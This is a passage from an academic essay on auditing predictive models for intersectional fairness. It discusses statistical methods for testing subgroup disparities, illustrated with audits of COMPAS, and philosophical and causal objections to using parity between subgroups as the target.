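With the correction, testing 2,592 subgroups instead of one requires less than four times as many people per subgroup. But every subgroup needs that many, so an audit with equal numbers in all 2,592 would take about 3.4 million people. A subgroup of five could never be flagged after the correction, because a model with a true accuracy of 85% would be wrong about all five with probability 0.15⁵, or about 0.00008, which is above the required 0.00002. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) works out the same kind of limit for statistical parity, giving the lowest share of rejections that could count as evidence at each subgroup size.

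Comparing two subgroups takes more data, because both rates are uncertain. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to calculate the required sample sizes for several metrics and for subgroups of unequal size. Metrics such as the false negative rate need still more data, because only people who have the outcome count towards them. In simulations for *KAISEN* (2026), which is about auditing clinical risk models, a test for a 5-point gap between two groups had a power of 15% with 1,000 patients per group, 73% with 8,000 and 88% with 12,000. None of the 78 subgroups in its benchmark had as many as 8,000 patients. The median subgroup had 308, and there were 30 Black uninsured patients.

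Tests detect a disparity more easily when the gap is larger or the subgroup has more members. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports that a planted gap of 0.15 reached significance in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five members and in about 95% when it had 120. It recommends treating a subgroup without a significant disparity as unresolved, and publishing its size, raw disparity and confidence interval. This is sensible, because if subgroups without a significant disparity were counted as fair, the smallest ones would look the fairest. Other proposals are to require evidence that a model meets a minimum standard, or to pool data across subgroups.

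### Why noise makes disparities look larger

Small samples cause the opposite error when an auditor reports a summary of the disparities without testing them. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six summaries, including the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest and the largest deviation from the average. All six overstated the true disparity on average. For the variance between groups, they give the exact amount:

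expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

In one of their simulations, a model is 80% accurate on each of 100 groups of 50 people. The true variance in accuracy between groups is zero, but the sampling variance of each group's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032. The measured accuracies therefore have a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points, and the best and worst groups are typically about 28 points apart.

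The excess grows as an auditor divides the same people into smaller groups. Even for a perfectly fair model, the gap measured by race, sex and age together will usually be larger than the gap measured by race alone. A rise in measured disparity from marginal groups to intersections is therefore weak evidence of fairness gerrymandering unless the auditor has allowed for noise.

Lum and colleagues allow for it by subtracting an estimate of the average sampling variance. Confidence intervals need a further correction. The usual way to compute them is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the statistic each time. Every resample adds its own sampling noise to the noise already in the data, so the auditor has to subtract roughly twice as much. In two of their simulations with 100 groups of 50, 95% intervals contained the true variance this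 often:

| | No correction | One correction | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equally accurate on all groups | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy from 10% to 90% | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

They also trained a classifier on the Adult census income data and compared its true positive rate (the share of high earners it identified) across groups by race and by age. In both cases, the uncorrected intervals indicated a real disparity, while the corrected intervals included zero. The classifier may still have been unfair, because the smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people, and a large disparity there could easily go undetected.

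### Bounds that hold for every subgroup at once

A corrected variance summarises all groups in one number, so it does not identify which subgroup fares badly. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed tests that do. They define the disparity of a subgroup G as

ε(G) = (average of L in G) − θ,

where L measures the model's performance on one person and θ is a target. To audit false positive rates, for example, an auditor keeps only people with negative true labels, sets L to 1 for those whom the model labels positive and 0 for the rest, and uses the overall false positive rate as θ. The auditor needs the model's predictions on data that played no part in training, but no access to the model itself.

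An auditor can use the tests to certify subgroups or to flag them. Certifying a subgroup means stating, with a known error probability, that performance on it is good enough. Flagging a subgroup means reporting it because the evidence shows a disparity above a tolerance. If the evidence is weak, the auditor can do neither.

To certify many subgroups, an auditor needs bounds on ε(G) that are all correct at once with, say, 95% probability. The obvious approach is to bootstrap the largest error. In each resample, the auditor records the largest error in any subgroup's estimated disparity, then uses the 95th percentile of these recorded errors as the margin for every subgroup.

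This fails because estimates for small subgroups are too erratic for the bootstrap to reproduce. If the model was right about all three members of a subgroup, it is right about them in every resample too, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty about that subgroup's accuracy. Even a correct margin would be of little use, because it would have to be wide enough for the three-person subgroup and the auditor would have to apply the same margin to all women.

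Cherian and Candès multiply each subgroup's error by the square of its share of the population (strictly, by its true share times its measured share). This shrinks the erratic contributions enough for the bootstrap to work, even for an infinite collection, provided that its VC dimension is finite. Undoing the multiplication gives each subgroup its own margin,

margin = t / share²,

where t is the critical value from the bootstrap. However, these margins are far too wide for small subgroups. Sampling error grows only as 1/√share, so a subgroup with 10% of the population should need a margin about 3.2 times as wide as the whole population's. The formula makes it 100 times as wide.

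They therefore rescale the errors before bootstrapping, so that the margin grows as 1/√share for every subgroup above a minimum share, such as 1%. Below that minimum, the margin grows as 1/share² again, and halving a subgroup's share from 1% to 0.5% makes it four times as wide. An auditor can still get bounds for a tiny subgroup, but they will be imprecise. Rescaling also slightly widens the margin for the largest subgroups.

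In one simulation, the subgroups were ranges of a single variable, and the aim was to certify those on which a model's mean squared error was below 0.5. The bounds certified these shares of the ranges that deserved it:

| Records | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 15% |
| 400 | 15% | 43% |
| 1,600 | 38% | 74% |

Rescaling helps a lot, but with 400 records the audit still failed to certify most of the ranges where the model performed well enough. The rescaled bounds were also slightly too optimistic. All of them should have held at once in 90% of trials, but did so in only 84% with 100 records and 88% with 1,600. The audit has much less power when the model's performance is only just good enough. In another simulation, a model produced intervals that should contain the true outcome 90% of the time. With 1,600 records, the audit certified only 5.5% of the ranges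 on which the model met that standard.

### Flagging with a limit on the share of mistakes

Cherian and Candès control the probability of even one false certificate, but for flags they control only the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. They consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. A false flag usually leads to a closer look, which may clear the model. After a false certificate, people may stop looking, and the members of the subgroup continue to suffer the errors.

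The auditor uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate. For each subgroup, the auditor computes a p-value, the probability of seeing a disparity at least this large if the true disparity equalled the tolerance. With m subgroups and a false discovery rate limit of α, the auditor finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × α/m, and flags the k subgroups with the smallest p-values.

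Suppose there are ten subgroups and the limit is 10%. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the p-values are 0.002, 0.009, 0.024, 0.038, 0.045 and five values above 0.15, it flags five subgroups. A Bonferroni correction at 10% would flag only the two with p-values of at most 0.01.

The procedure can exceed its limit if the tests depend on each other in certain ways, which is a concern when subgroups overlap. Cherian and Candès proved that it stays within the limit in large samples if the subgroups do not overlap, or if L takes only the values 0 and 1, as it does for false positives. In the second case the p-values tend to rise and fall together, which does not break the guarantee. The proof assumes that the auditor knows the target θ in advance, but most audits estimate it from the same data. This may not matter much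 in practice, because the false discovery rate stayed well below the 10% limit in simulations with Californian census data, including two tasks that broke the assumptions.

The limit applies to the whole list of flags, so it can mislead people who read only part of the list. Suppose an audit flags 20 subgroups, of which 18 overlap heavily and reflect one real problem with young defendants. The other two flags could both be false, and still only 10% of the list would be wrong. The guarantee doesn't protect someone who cares only about those two subgroups.

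The procedure also needs a finite list of subgroups. For infinite collections, such as all linear threshold rules, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the audit data. The auditor uses one part to find candidates, for instance by fitting a regression tree and treating each of its final branches as a subgroup, and tests only those candidates on the other part. Because the second part did not influence the choice of candidates, chance patterns in the first part do not count as evidence. Splitting does reduce power, since testing on half the data makes the smallest detectable gap about 1.4 times as large.

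### The COMPAS audit

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Cherian and Candès used ProPublica's data on 6,781 people to look for other affected subgroups among the intersections of race, sex and age group. They flagged those whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above the overall rate, with a false discovery rate of 10%. They give the number of subgroups as 58 in their introduction and 48 in their results, although both passages describe the same audit.

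Nearly every subgroup of people under 25 was on the list, whatever their race or sex. Among Black defendants, the audit found the disparity mainly in the younger ones, which a comparison by race alone would not have shown.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, argued that a fairer test was the positive predictive value, the share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend. Using 2,525 Black and white defendants with that label, Cherian and Candès certified with 90% confidence that this share was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants, so the label was, if anything, more reliable for them. But Cherian and Candès could flag women, women under 25 and white women under 25, for whom the share was at least 5 points below average.

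### Scanning for the worst-fitting subgroup

*Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) had earlier handled the number of tests differently. Its method searches for the subgroup that a model's probabilities fit worst, then tests whether a search over that many subgroups would have found a fit as bad by chance. A subgroup is defined by choosing one or more values of each attribute, such as men of any race who are under 25 or over 45. Four attributes with five values each allow (2⁵ − 1)⁴ = 923,521 subgroups.

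The score of a subgroup compares two explanations of its outcomes. Either the model's probabilities are right, or every member's odds are off by the same factor q:

score = max over q of [ log q × (number of outcomes) − Σ log(1 − p + q × p) ],

where p is each member's predicted probability. Suppose 200 people all have a predicted probability of 0.3, but 100 of them have the outcome. The best-fitting q is 2.33, which turns a 30% chance into an even one, and the score is 17.4. For 20 people with ten outcomes, the score is only 1.7, so a small subgroup needs a more extreme error to stand out.

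Because scoring every subgroup would take too long, the method fixes all attributes but one and finds the highest-scoring set of values for that attribute. A mathematical property of the score lets the method sort the values and check only a few sets. It then moves to the next attribute and continues until the score stops rising. The result may not be the worst subgroup overall, but the search takes roughly linear instead of exponential time. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) builds on the same kind of fast search.

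To test for significance, Zhang and Neill simulate outcomes from the model's probabilities, as if the model were correct, and repeat the whole search on each simulated dataset. If fewer than 5% of the simulations produce a score at least as high as the one from the real data, the finding is significant at the 5% level. Repeating the whole search already accounts for the many subgroups searched, so no separate correction is needed.

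In experiments, they planted errors affecting 100 people and compared the scan with a lasso regression, which estimates a separate effect for each combination of attributes. Both had a false positive rate of 5%. When the errors were spread over several related combinations, the scan detected them about 60% of the time and the regression about 25%. The regression did better when all the errors were in one combination of two or three attributes, so the scan's advantage comes from adding up weak signals.

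The scan was applied to 6,172 COMPAS defendants and first found that the scores made too little use of criminal history. Defendants with more than five prior offences had a predicted reoffending rate of 60% and an actual rate of 72%, while those with none had a predicted rate of 38% and an actual rate of 29%. After the predictions were adjusted for prior offences, the scan found two more subgroups with inaccurate predictions. Men under 25 had a predicted rate of 50% and an actual rate of 60%. Women charged with misdemeanours whose scores were 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 had a predicted rate of 38% and an actual rate of 21%. It is hard to see why this subgroup should include scores of 3 and 6 but not 4 and 5, and a significance test cannot show whether such a subgroup has any social meaning.

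Whether a test flags a subgroup depends on the fairness metric as well as the evidence. In the two COMPAS audits, Cherian and Candès found that false positives were too common among young defendants, while Zhang and Neill found that predictions for young men were too low. Both findings can be true because young men reoffend more often than average. Even scores that understate their risk may put many of them in the high-risk category, including many who will not reoffend.

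Zhang and Neill also checked findings from several datasets on held-out data. The errors in the flagged subgroups were still in the same direction, but smaller. A search for the largest error tends to select subgroups where chance has inflated the error, so auditors should estimate the size of a disparity on data not used in the search.

### Testing without resampling

Bootstrapping thousands of subgroups can be slow. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, avoid it with a method that reweights the data. Suppose a model is wrong about five of ten people in a subgroup, and the question is whether the true error rate could be 30%. Each person starts with a weight of 0.1. To bring the weighted error rate down to 30%, the auditor lowers the weight of the five errors to 0.06 each and raises the others to 0.14. The test statistic measures how far the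 weights had to move:

−2 × log(0.6⁵ × 1.4⁵) ≈ 1.7.

If the hypothesis is true, this statistic follows a known distribution in large samples and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. An error rate of 30% therefore remains plausible. With 50 errors among 100 people, the statistic is 17.4, so the test rejects a 30% error rate.

In a simulation with ten groups and 4,000 records, 2,000 audits took 50 minutes with the bootstrap and 28 minutes with this method. A simplified version, which measures the change in weights by squared distance, took about two seconds. With 8,000 records, the 95% confidence regions from both versions contained the true disparities about 95% of the time, compared with about 93% for the bootstrap. The gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in speed. The comparison used the bootstrap without rescaling, and Cherian and Candès found that the same bootstrap came close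 to its stated level in their simulations. Also, with 2,000 records in ten groups, the simplified version's regions contained the true disparities only 91% of the time.

To flag violations, Tang and colleagues combine their test with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. They simulated two groups with a tolerance of 0.05, on a scale where the random noise has a standard deviation of 1. The false discovery rate never exceeded 1.6%, well below the 5% limit. The procedure detected 56% of the violations when the disparities were 0.075 and 0.225, and 98% when they were 0.2 and 0.6.

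Their certificates are much weaker than those of Cherian and Candès, because they count a model as fair whenever the test fails to rule out zero disparity. If the overall error rate is 30%, the subgroup of ten people above would pass, even though the model was wrong on half of them. Less data makes a certificate easier to get, so a developer could get one by testing on very few people.

### Tolerances and early warnings

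With enough data, a test for zero disparity will flag even differences too small to matter. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, therefore test whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance the auditor set in advance. They offer a strict test for formal findings, where a false accusation could do serious harm, and more sensitive tests for early warnings, where missing a problem could be worse. They call the strict test "violation certification", but it is a form of flagging because it establishes that a disparity is too large.

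They simulated 1,000 people in 26 groups, with a tolerance of 0.25 standard deviations and a false discovery limit of 5%. The results for the strict test, the most sensitive test and an ordinary t-test were:

| | Strict | Most sensitive | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate, no disparity in any group | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| False discovery rate, every group exactly at the tolerance | 5% | 90% | 3% |
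| Violations detected, every group 0.25 above the tolerance | 29% | 59% | 25% |
| Violations detected, every group 0.5 above the tolerance | 91% | 95% | 90% |

With about 38 people per group, the strict test misses most moderate violations. It is only slightly better than the t-test here, but its advantage is larger on skewed data. In a simulation with skewed data where every group was 0.1 above the tolerance, the strict test detected 60% of the violations and the t-test detected 28%.

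The sensitive test gains its extra power inefficiently. Part of its statistic compares two random halves of the same subgroup, which gives no information about the disparity and adds a 5% chance of a random alarm. By the large-sample formulas, one such test raises a false alarm 12.6% of the time when the disparity exactly equals the tolerance. If a violation is large enough for an ordinary one-sided test with the same false alarm rate to detect it 80% of the time, the sensitive test detects it only 73% of the time. An auditor who wants earlier warnings would do better to use an ordinary test with a less strict significance level.

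On COMPAS, the strict test gives a 90% lower bound of 2.51 percentage points for the difference in positive predictive value between Black and white defendants, which counts as a violation at a tolerance of 1 point but not at 3. Tang and colleagues describe this bound as stronger than Cherian and Candès's 1.87 points, but they used 2,174 defendants instead of 2,525, so the difference may partly reflect the data. They also report that the positive predictive value for white women under 25 is at least 15.4 points below average. The 90% confidence applies to this bound alone, without correction for the other subgroups they examined. The finding is more credible because the earlier audit flagged the same subgroup after correcting for multiple tests, although both audits used records from the same ProPublica collection.

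### Splitting the data one attribute at a time

All of these tests except the subset scan need a list of subgroups. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) finds them by dividing the data repeatedly, like a decision tree. To test whether a model's errors depend on age, the method sorts people by age and keeps a running total of each error minus the average error. If age makes no difference, the total fluctuates around zero. If the model underrates everyone under 25, the total moves steadily away from zero up to age 25 and then turns back. The method compares the largest departure from zero with its known distribution, splits the data at that point if the result is significant, and repeats the process in each part. A Bonferroni correction accounts for the number of attributes. The auditor does not have to choose age bands in advance. A second running total, of squared errors, shows whether predictions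 are less consistent for some people.

Debelak compared this with a version that shuffles group membership at random to see how large a difference chance would produce, and with an existing search tool called SliceLine. The simulation imitated automated essay scoring on a scale from 1 to 4, with 500 essays and five yes-or-no attributes, one of which affected the errors. The methods reported a disparity in these shares of trials:

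| Difference in average error | Running total | Shuffling | SliceLine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 4% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 7% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 9% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 35% | 66% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 88% | 96% |

The SliceLine figures use a threshold that Debelak tuned for sensitivity. With the default threshold, SliceLine never reported anything, and with the tuned one it raised a false alarm in 94% of trials with only 100 essays. The running total was clearly the best of the three, but it too lost power on small groups. For a difference of 0.25, it detected the disparity 91% of the time when the affected group had 100 of the 500 essays, but only 32% when the group had 50.

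FairTree can also identify the wrong attribute as the cause of a disparity. When girls and boys tended to choose different essay topics and the model penalised one topic, FairTree using the running total always found a disparity but identified its cause correctly in only 66% of trials.

Its most serious weakness for intersectional audits is that it examines one attribute at a time before each split. In one simulation, the model penalised only boys who wrote on a particular topic, and the running total detected this every time. But boys as a whole also fared worse than girls in that simulation, a difference the tree could split on. In the gerrymandered example where every score is 0.5, the average error is zero for each sex and each race, and the squared error is the same for everyone. The tree would never make its first split, so it would report no disparity.

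## The objection that parity between subgroups is the wrong target

A significance test can show that a disparity between subgroups is real, but not that removing it would make a model fairer. Some philosophers think removing it often wouldn't, because equal rates leave the causes of discrimination in place. Some statisticians object to parity as a target because a good model will often perform unequally across subgroups, so unequal performance is poor evidence that anything is wrong with the model.

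### Attributes or systems of oppression

Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, objects to any definition under which a model is fair when some statistic is about equal across combinations of protected attributes. Her objection covers the definitions of both Kearns and colleagues and Foulds and colleagues. She argues that intersectionality is mainly about how racism, sexism and other systems of oppression work together. Black women are oppressed because of how society treats people with those identities, so a method that only combines race and gender labels leaves out the cause of the harm.

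Her main example is the face-analysis programs in Gender Shades, which made most of their errors on darker-skinned women, partly because the training photographs included few such women. Kong suggests that the people who collect images may think of white men as typical human beings, and that development teams made up mostly of white men may not notice the gap. In her account, nobody intends to discriminate. Equalising the error rates would fix one product without changing the conditions that produced it.

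The obvious reply is that someone has to find a disparity before anyone can trace its causes. Kong herself relies on an audit of subgroups for this example, and she calls equalising rates across subgroups a step forward. In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) reviewed 30 papers on AI and intersectionality and found that most reduced intersectionality to fairness metrics over demographic subgroups, with little about social context. They don't reject subgroup fairness either, but want researchers to combine it with an account of who holds power and how the inequality arose. Measurement can therefore serve structural remedies, but this doesn't answer Kong's main claim that a model can pass every such measurement and still be unfair.

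Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested a narrower version of her complaint. They asked whether the usual metrics can distinguish discrimination that adds up across attributes from discrimination that arises only at a combination. Consider two lenders with these acceptance rates:

| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
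|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lender | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Second lender | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

At the first lender, being Black and being a woman each carry a penalty of 10 percentage points, and both penalties apply to Black women. At the second, only Black women are at a disadvantage. Both lenders have the same differential fairness score, ε = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

Kanubala and Valera simulated loan decisions with additive bias and with intersectional bias. The metrics rose as either kind grew stronger, so a high score could come from either. They also conclude that the metrics are more sensitive to additive bias, but this is less convincing because they set the two kinds at different strengths. Their "intersectional" dataset also does not fit their own definition, which requires no overall gap between women and men, because changing the outcome only for Black women shifts the average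 for all women.

An auditor can tell the two lenders apart by taking Black women's rate, subtracting the rates for Black men and white women, and adding the rate for white men. The result is zero for the first lender and −20 points for the second. This calculation would probably not satisfy Kong, since it shows a pattern in the decisions but not where the pattern came from.

### Splitting groups forever or stopping somewhere

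Kong's second argument is a dilemma, which she illustrates with an imaginary hiring algorithm. A company trains it on 25 years of applications to predict who will stay at least four years and be promoted. Because the company hardly ever promoted Asian women, the algorithm favours white men over them. The company therefore equalises hiring rates across race and sex. But suppose Asian men with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities did well at the company, while Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees did badly. The algorithm will favour the first group over the second. Kong asks whether the second group needs protection too, or whether its poor record is a coincidence.

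If it does need protection, then so might groups defined by age, disability, first language and much else. If the company keeps splitting groups, each will eventually contain one person, and a rule that gives every individual the same chance no longer addresses race or sex in particular. If the company stops earlier, it chooses to leave some groups out. Kong considers this another form of fairness gerrymandering, the problem that subgroup definitions were meant to prevent.

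Kearns and colleagues do have a principled limit on which subgroups to include, since they allow the class of rules defining them to be only as rich as data can verify, and the auditor doesn't pick the groups one by one. The class can still be broad enough to include quite specific groups. If the company records citizenship and university location, "Asian, male, US citizen, West Coast degree" is a conjunction of four attributes, so an audit can cover these men without anyone first deciding whether they deserve protection.

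This reply stops the regress, but it doesn't fully answer the charge of arbitrary selection. Kong wanted to know whether the men's disadvantage was an injustice, and the richness of the class doesn't bear on that. An audit would treat a disparity against them the same as an equally large one against Asian women. The limit also isn't neutral in its effects, since a group may be rare in the data because employers have long excluded it. Himmelreich and colleagues accept that nobody can verify fairness for very small groups, but they still object to size weighting because it leaves those groups unprotected. It is reasonable to limit an audit's promises to what data can verify, but that doesn't imply that the people outside the limit matter less.

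The reply helps even less with Kong's airport example. The design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary, describes a body scanner whose operator must select "male" or "female" for each passenger. The machine compares the passenger's body with a statistical norm for that sex, and for Costanza-Chock either choice triggers an alarm. Scanners are also prone to false alarms over hairstyles popular among Black women, so Kong expects Black nonbinary people to fare even worse. To check this, an auditor would need to know which passengers are nonbinary. The system has no such category, so a richer class of rules over the recorded attributes would not help.

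An airport could add a category for nonbinary passengers and compare false alarm rates. That would be useful, but someone would first have to notice that the category was missing, which is why Kong calls relevance a political question as well as a statistical one. Parity would also be a strange goal here, because the airport could reach it by searching everyone else more often. Nonbinary passengers would still need a scanner that does not compare them with a male or female norm.

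### Political choices can still have reasons

Kong says that any line between relevant and irrelevant subgroups can be criticized as arbitrary. But a choice can be criticized as arbitrary without being so. Kong must also choose which systems of oppression to examine in a given case, and she would presumably defend her choice with history and the testimony of the people affected. An auditor can defend a list of subgroups with the same evidence.

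Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, argues that the regress is a serious problem "only in the abstract". Crenshaw compared only Black and white men and women, which was enough for her purpose. Someone who wants to show that a supposedly objective model discriminates may need only one attribute, while someone assessing whether it breaks the law needs the legally protected ones. Wang also describes a set of stereotype tests that, without such judgement, applied every template to every group. It treated "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype because people say this about women.

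Wang considers expertise in the field a useful but not definitive guide, which leaves open who should count as an expert. For tools that predict reoffending, Kong would consult defendants and prisoners as well as judges and lawyers. She would not simply adopt the law's list of protected attributes, because the law has only recently begun to recognise sexual orientation and gender identity. The two positions are fairly close, since both allow a list of subgroups provided that the people who draw it up can give reasons for it and revise it when someone shows that it leaves out a harm. I think this is the best available answer to the dilemma, though it means giving up the hope that a mathematical criterion could settle the choice.

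Gasdaglis and Madva point out in *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal* that the regress also threatens intersectionality. Suppose twelve Asian American women sue over race-based sexual harassment. If every further attribute changes the nature of the discrimination, the defendant can deny that the women suffered the same wrong by pointing out that some have Vietnamese heritage and others Chinese, or that some are middle-class and others working-class. Gasdaglis and Madva therefore treat intersectionality as a guide to inquiry. Researchers should keep asking whether another difference matters, without assuming that every difference does.

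In an experiment they cite, participants recommended lower starting salaries for a straight Black man and a gay white man than for a straight white man, but not for a gay Black man. Nobody could have predicted that result from the separate effects of race and sexuality. This suggests that an auditor should start with a short list of subgroups and extend it when there is evidence that a further split matters.

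In *Intersectional Feminist Theory as a Non-Ideal Theory* (2022), Kong defends intersectionality by arguing that the regress arises only if identities are fixed. In practice, she argues, what it means to be Asian changes with a person's circumstances and relation to power. This may protect the theory, but a database stores identities as fixed values, so an auditor still has to decide where to stop dividing people into subgroups.

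### When equal rates preserve an unequal field

Kong's third argument is that parity can be unfair even when everyone agrees on the groups. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy graduate programme. Parity at an admission rate of one third would admit ten white men and one Black woman. Black people earned only 1.1% of US philosophy doctorates, according to a 2018 survey, compared with 8.8% of all doctorates. Kong argues that equal admission rates reproduce this shortage. She thinks fairness may require admitting two or all three of the women.

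If there are 11 places, the definitions from earlier sections rate the options as follows:

| Black women admitted | White men admitted | Black women's share of places | Weighted disparity for Black women | Differential fairness ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 0.03 | infinite |
| 1 | 10 | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 18% | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 8 | 27% | 0.06 | infinite |

Under size-weighted parity, admitting two of the three women is exactly as unfair as admitting none. Under differential fairness, admitting all three is as bad as admitting none, because no Black woman is then refused. These definitions penalise a disparity in either direction, so they can rule out a remedy for the harm as well as the harm itself.

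A one-sided requirement would avoid this. Black women's admission rate could exceed the overall rate but not fall below it, which would permit Kong's remedy without requiring it. However, someone would have to decide which groups get this protection, and no metric can settle Kong's claim that fairness may demand a higher rate, because that is a question of justice. The remedy also faces legal obstacles. Wang notes that American courts apply their strictest standard of review to an algorithm's use of race, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

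None of the four options changes who applies. Kong blames the small number of Black women applicants partly on a lack of mentors and on departments that do not take Black feminist philosophy seriously, and admission rates measure neither. Other harms occur without anyone being accepted or rejected, so there are no rates to equalise. In research by Safiya Noble that Kong cites, a Google image search for unprofessional hairstyles for work returned pictures of Black women, while a search for professional ones returned pictures of white women.

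Kong therefore distinguishes weak fairness (removing bias from an algorithm) from strong fairness (using algorithms to make society fairer). For example, a court could use a reoffending score to offer people help with poverty or addiction instead of imprisoning them. A false positive would then lead to unneeded help instead of unneeded prison, so a high false positive rate would no longer indicate the same harm. This is a good reason to ask what a decision does to people before choosing a metric. However, Kong gives developers questions to consider but no test of whether they have succeeded. They would still need to measure, for instance, whether Black women received the help.

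### Why the best possible model can perform unequally

The causal objection, which does not depend on any theory of oppression, builds on the earlier examples showing that accurate scores can produce unequal error rates. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) use causal graphs (diagrams with arrows from causes to effects) to work out when this will happen. Their graphs include the characteristics a model uses, the outcome it predicts and the person's subgroup.

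In the simplest graph, an arrow runs from the characteristics to the outcome. Suppose the characteristic is heavy exposure to air pollution and the outcome is lung disease. A double-headed arrow joins subgroup and exposure. It represents an unrecorded factor, such as where people live, that makes exposure more common in one subgroup. No arrow joins subgroup and disease directly, so two people with the same exposure have the same risk whichever subgroup they belong to. Pfohl and colleagues call this pattern covariate shift.

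Now suppose that 60% of heavily exposed people become ill and 10% of everyone else. The best possible model gives these two groups scores of 0.6 and 0.1, and the clinic flags anyone who scores above 0.5. With 100 people in each subgroup, the results are:

| | Subgroup A | Subgroup B |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily exposed | 50 | 20 |
| Become ill | 35 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 84% |
| False positive rate | 31% | 10% |
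| Share of ill people missed | 14% | 40% |
| Share of flagged people who become ill | 60% | 60% |

The model makes the best use of the information it has about both subgroups. Even so, an auditor who compares accuracy or false positives will conclude that it treats subgroup A badly, and one who compares missed cases will conclude the same about subgroup B. To raise subgroup B's false positive rate to 31%, the clinic would have to flag about 18 more people in that subgroup, of whom only about two would become ill.

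Pfohl and colleagues examined six such patterns and found that the best possible model is guaranteed to have equal error rates in only one. In that case, the outcome is more common in one subgroup, but people with the same outcome have similar characteristics whichever subgroup they belong to, and the model does not use subgroup membership. If the best model uses subgroup membership, its scores are calibrated within every subgroup in all six patterns. Calibration is therefore a more reliable sign of a good model than parity, although a poor model can also be calibrated.

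### Comparing like with like

Pfohl and colleagues do not want auditors to stop comparing subgroups. They recommend adding a controlled comparison, which reweights the whole population to resemble one subgroup and then checks whether the model still performs differently on that subgroup. In the example, the model is right about 60% of heavily exposed people and 90% of everyone else. If 20% of the population were heavily exposed, as in subgroup B, its accuracy would be

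0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 90% = 84%,

which is exactly its accuracy on subgroup B. Exposure therefore explains the whole gap. If the model had been right about only 78% of subgroup B, the remaining 6 points would suggest that the same exposure carries a different risk there, and that the model might need more information.

Auditors should choose what to control for using knowledge of what causes the outcome. They can also check whether adding each person's subgroup to the model's inputs improves its predictions. On Californian census data, Pfohl and colleagues found that recorded characteristics explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups in predicting high income than in predicting enrolment in public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the insurance model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group.

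A bad model can pass the controlled comparison, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. If the clinic's model labelled everyone healthy, it would be wrong about the same share of heavily exposed people in both subgroups, so the comparison would show no gap. The comparison also reveals little when the recorded characteristics almost identify the subgroup, because hardly anyone outside the subgroup resembles its members. American neighbourhoods are often segregated by race, so controlling for a detailed address could make a racial gap disappear whatever its cause.

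A deeper problem is that the difference explaining a model's performance may itself be unjust. If housing discrimination pushed subgroup A into polluted streets, their exposure to pollution explains the model's performance but is still wrong. Kong would want to change the housing and the air. Pfohl and colleagues assume that accurate prediction serves fairness, and they leave open when it is right to control for such differences.

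Their objection is also weaker where a good model should make almost no errors. The programs in Gender Shades were almost always right about lighter-skinned men, which suggests that a photograph usually contains enough information for the task. The programs' higher error rates for darker-skinned women were therefore probably avoidable. Unequal error rates are weaker evidence of a fault in predictions of illness, reoffending or loan repayment, where much of the outcome is unpredictable.

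### People missing from the data

Everything so far assumes that the data represent the population. If they do not, even calibration within subgroups can mislead. In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, people without the outcome have an 80% chance of entering the data in either subgroup. People with the outcome have a 50% chance in one subgroup and 25% in the other. This could happen in medicine if ill people in one subgroup were less likely to reach a hospital.

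Suppose that, among people with a certain profile, 40% in each subgroup have the outcome. The data will show rates of 29% in the first subgroup and 17% in the second. A model that learns these rates will look perfectly calibrated to an auditor whose data were collected the same way, but it will understate the true risk by 11 percentage points for the first subgroup and 23 for the second.

The damage depends on why people are missing. If entry into the data depends only on characteristics that the model uses, the best possible model remains accurate in the full population. If entry depends only on the outcome, the scores of the best model that uses subgroup membership will be wrong, but people with the same score will still have the same risk in every subgroup. If entry depends on both outcome and subgroup, as in the simulation, people with the same score may have different risks in different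 subgroups. An auditor can't tell from the observed records which case applies, and so has to find out how people came to be included in the data or left out of it.

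## How should small subgroups be judged when data are scarce?

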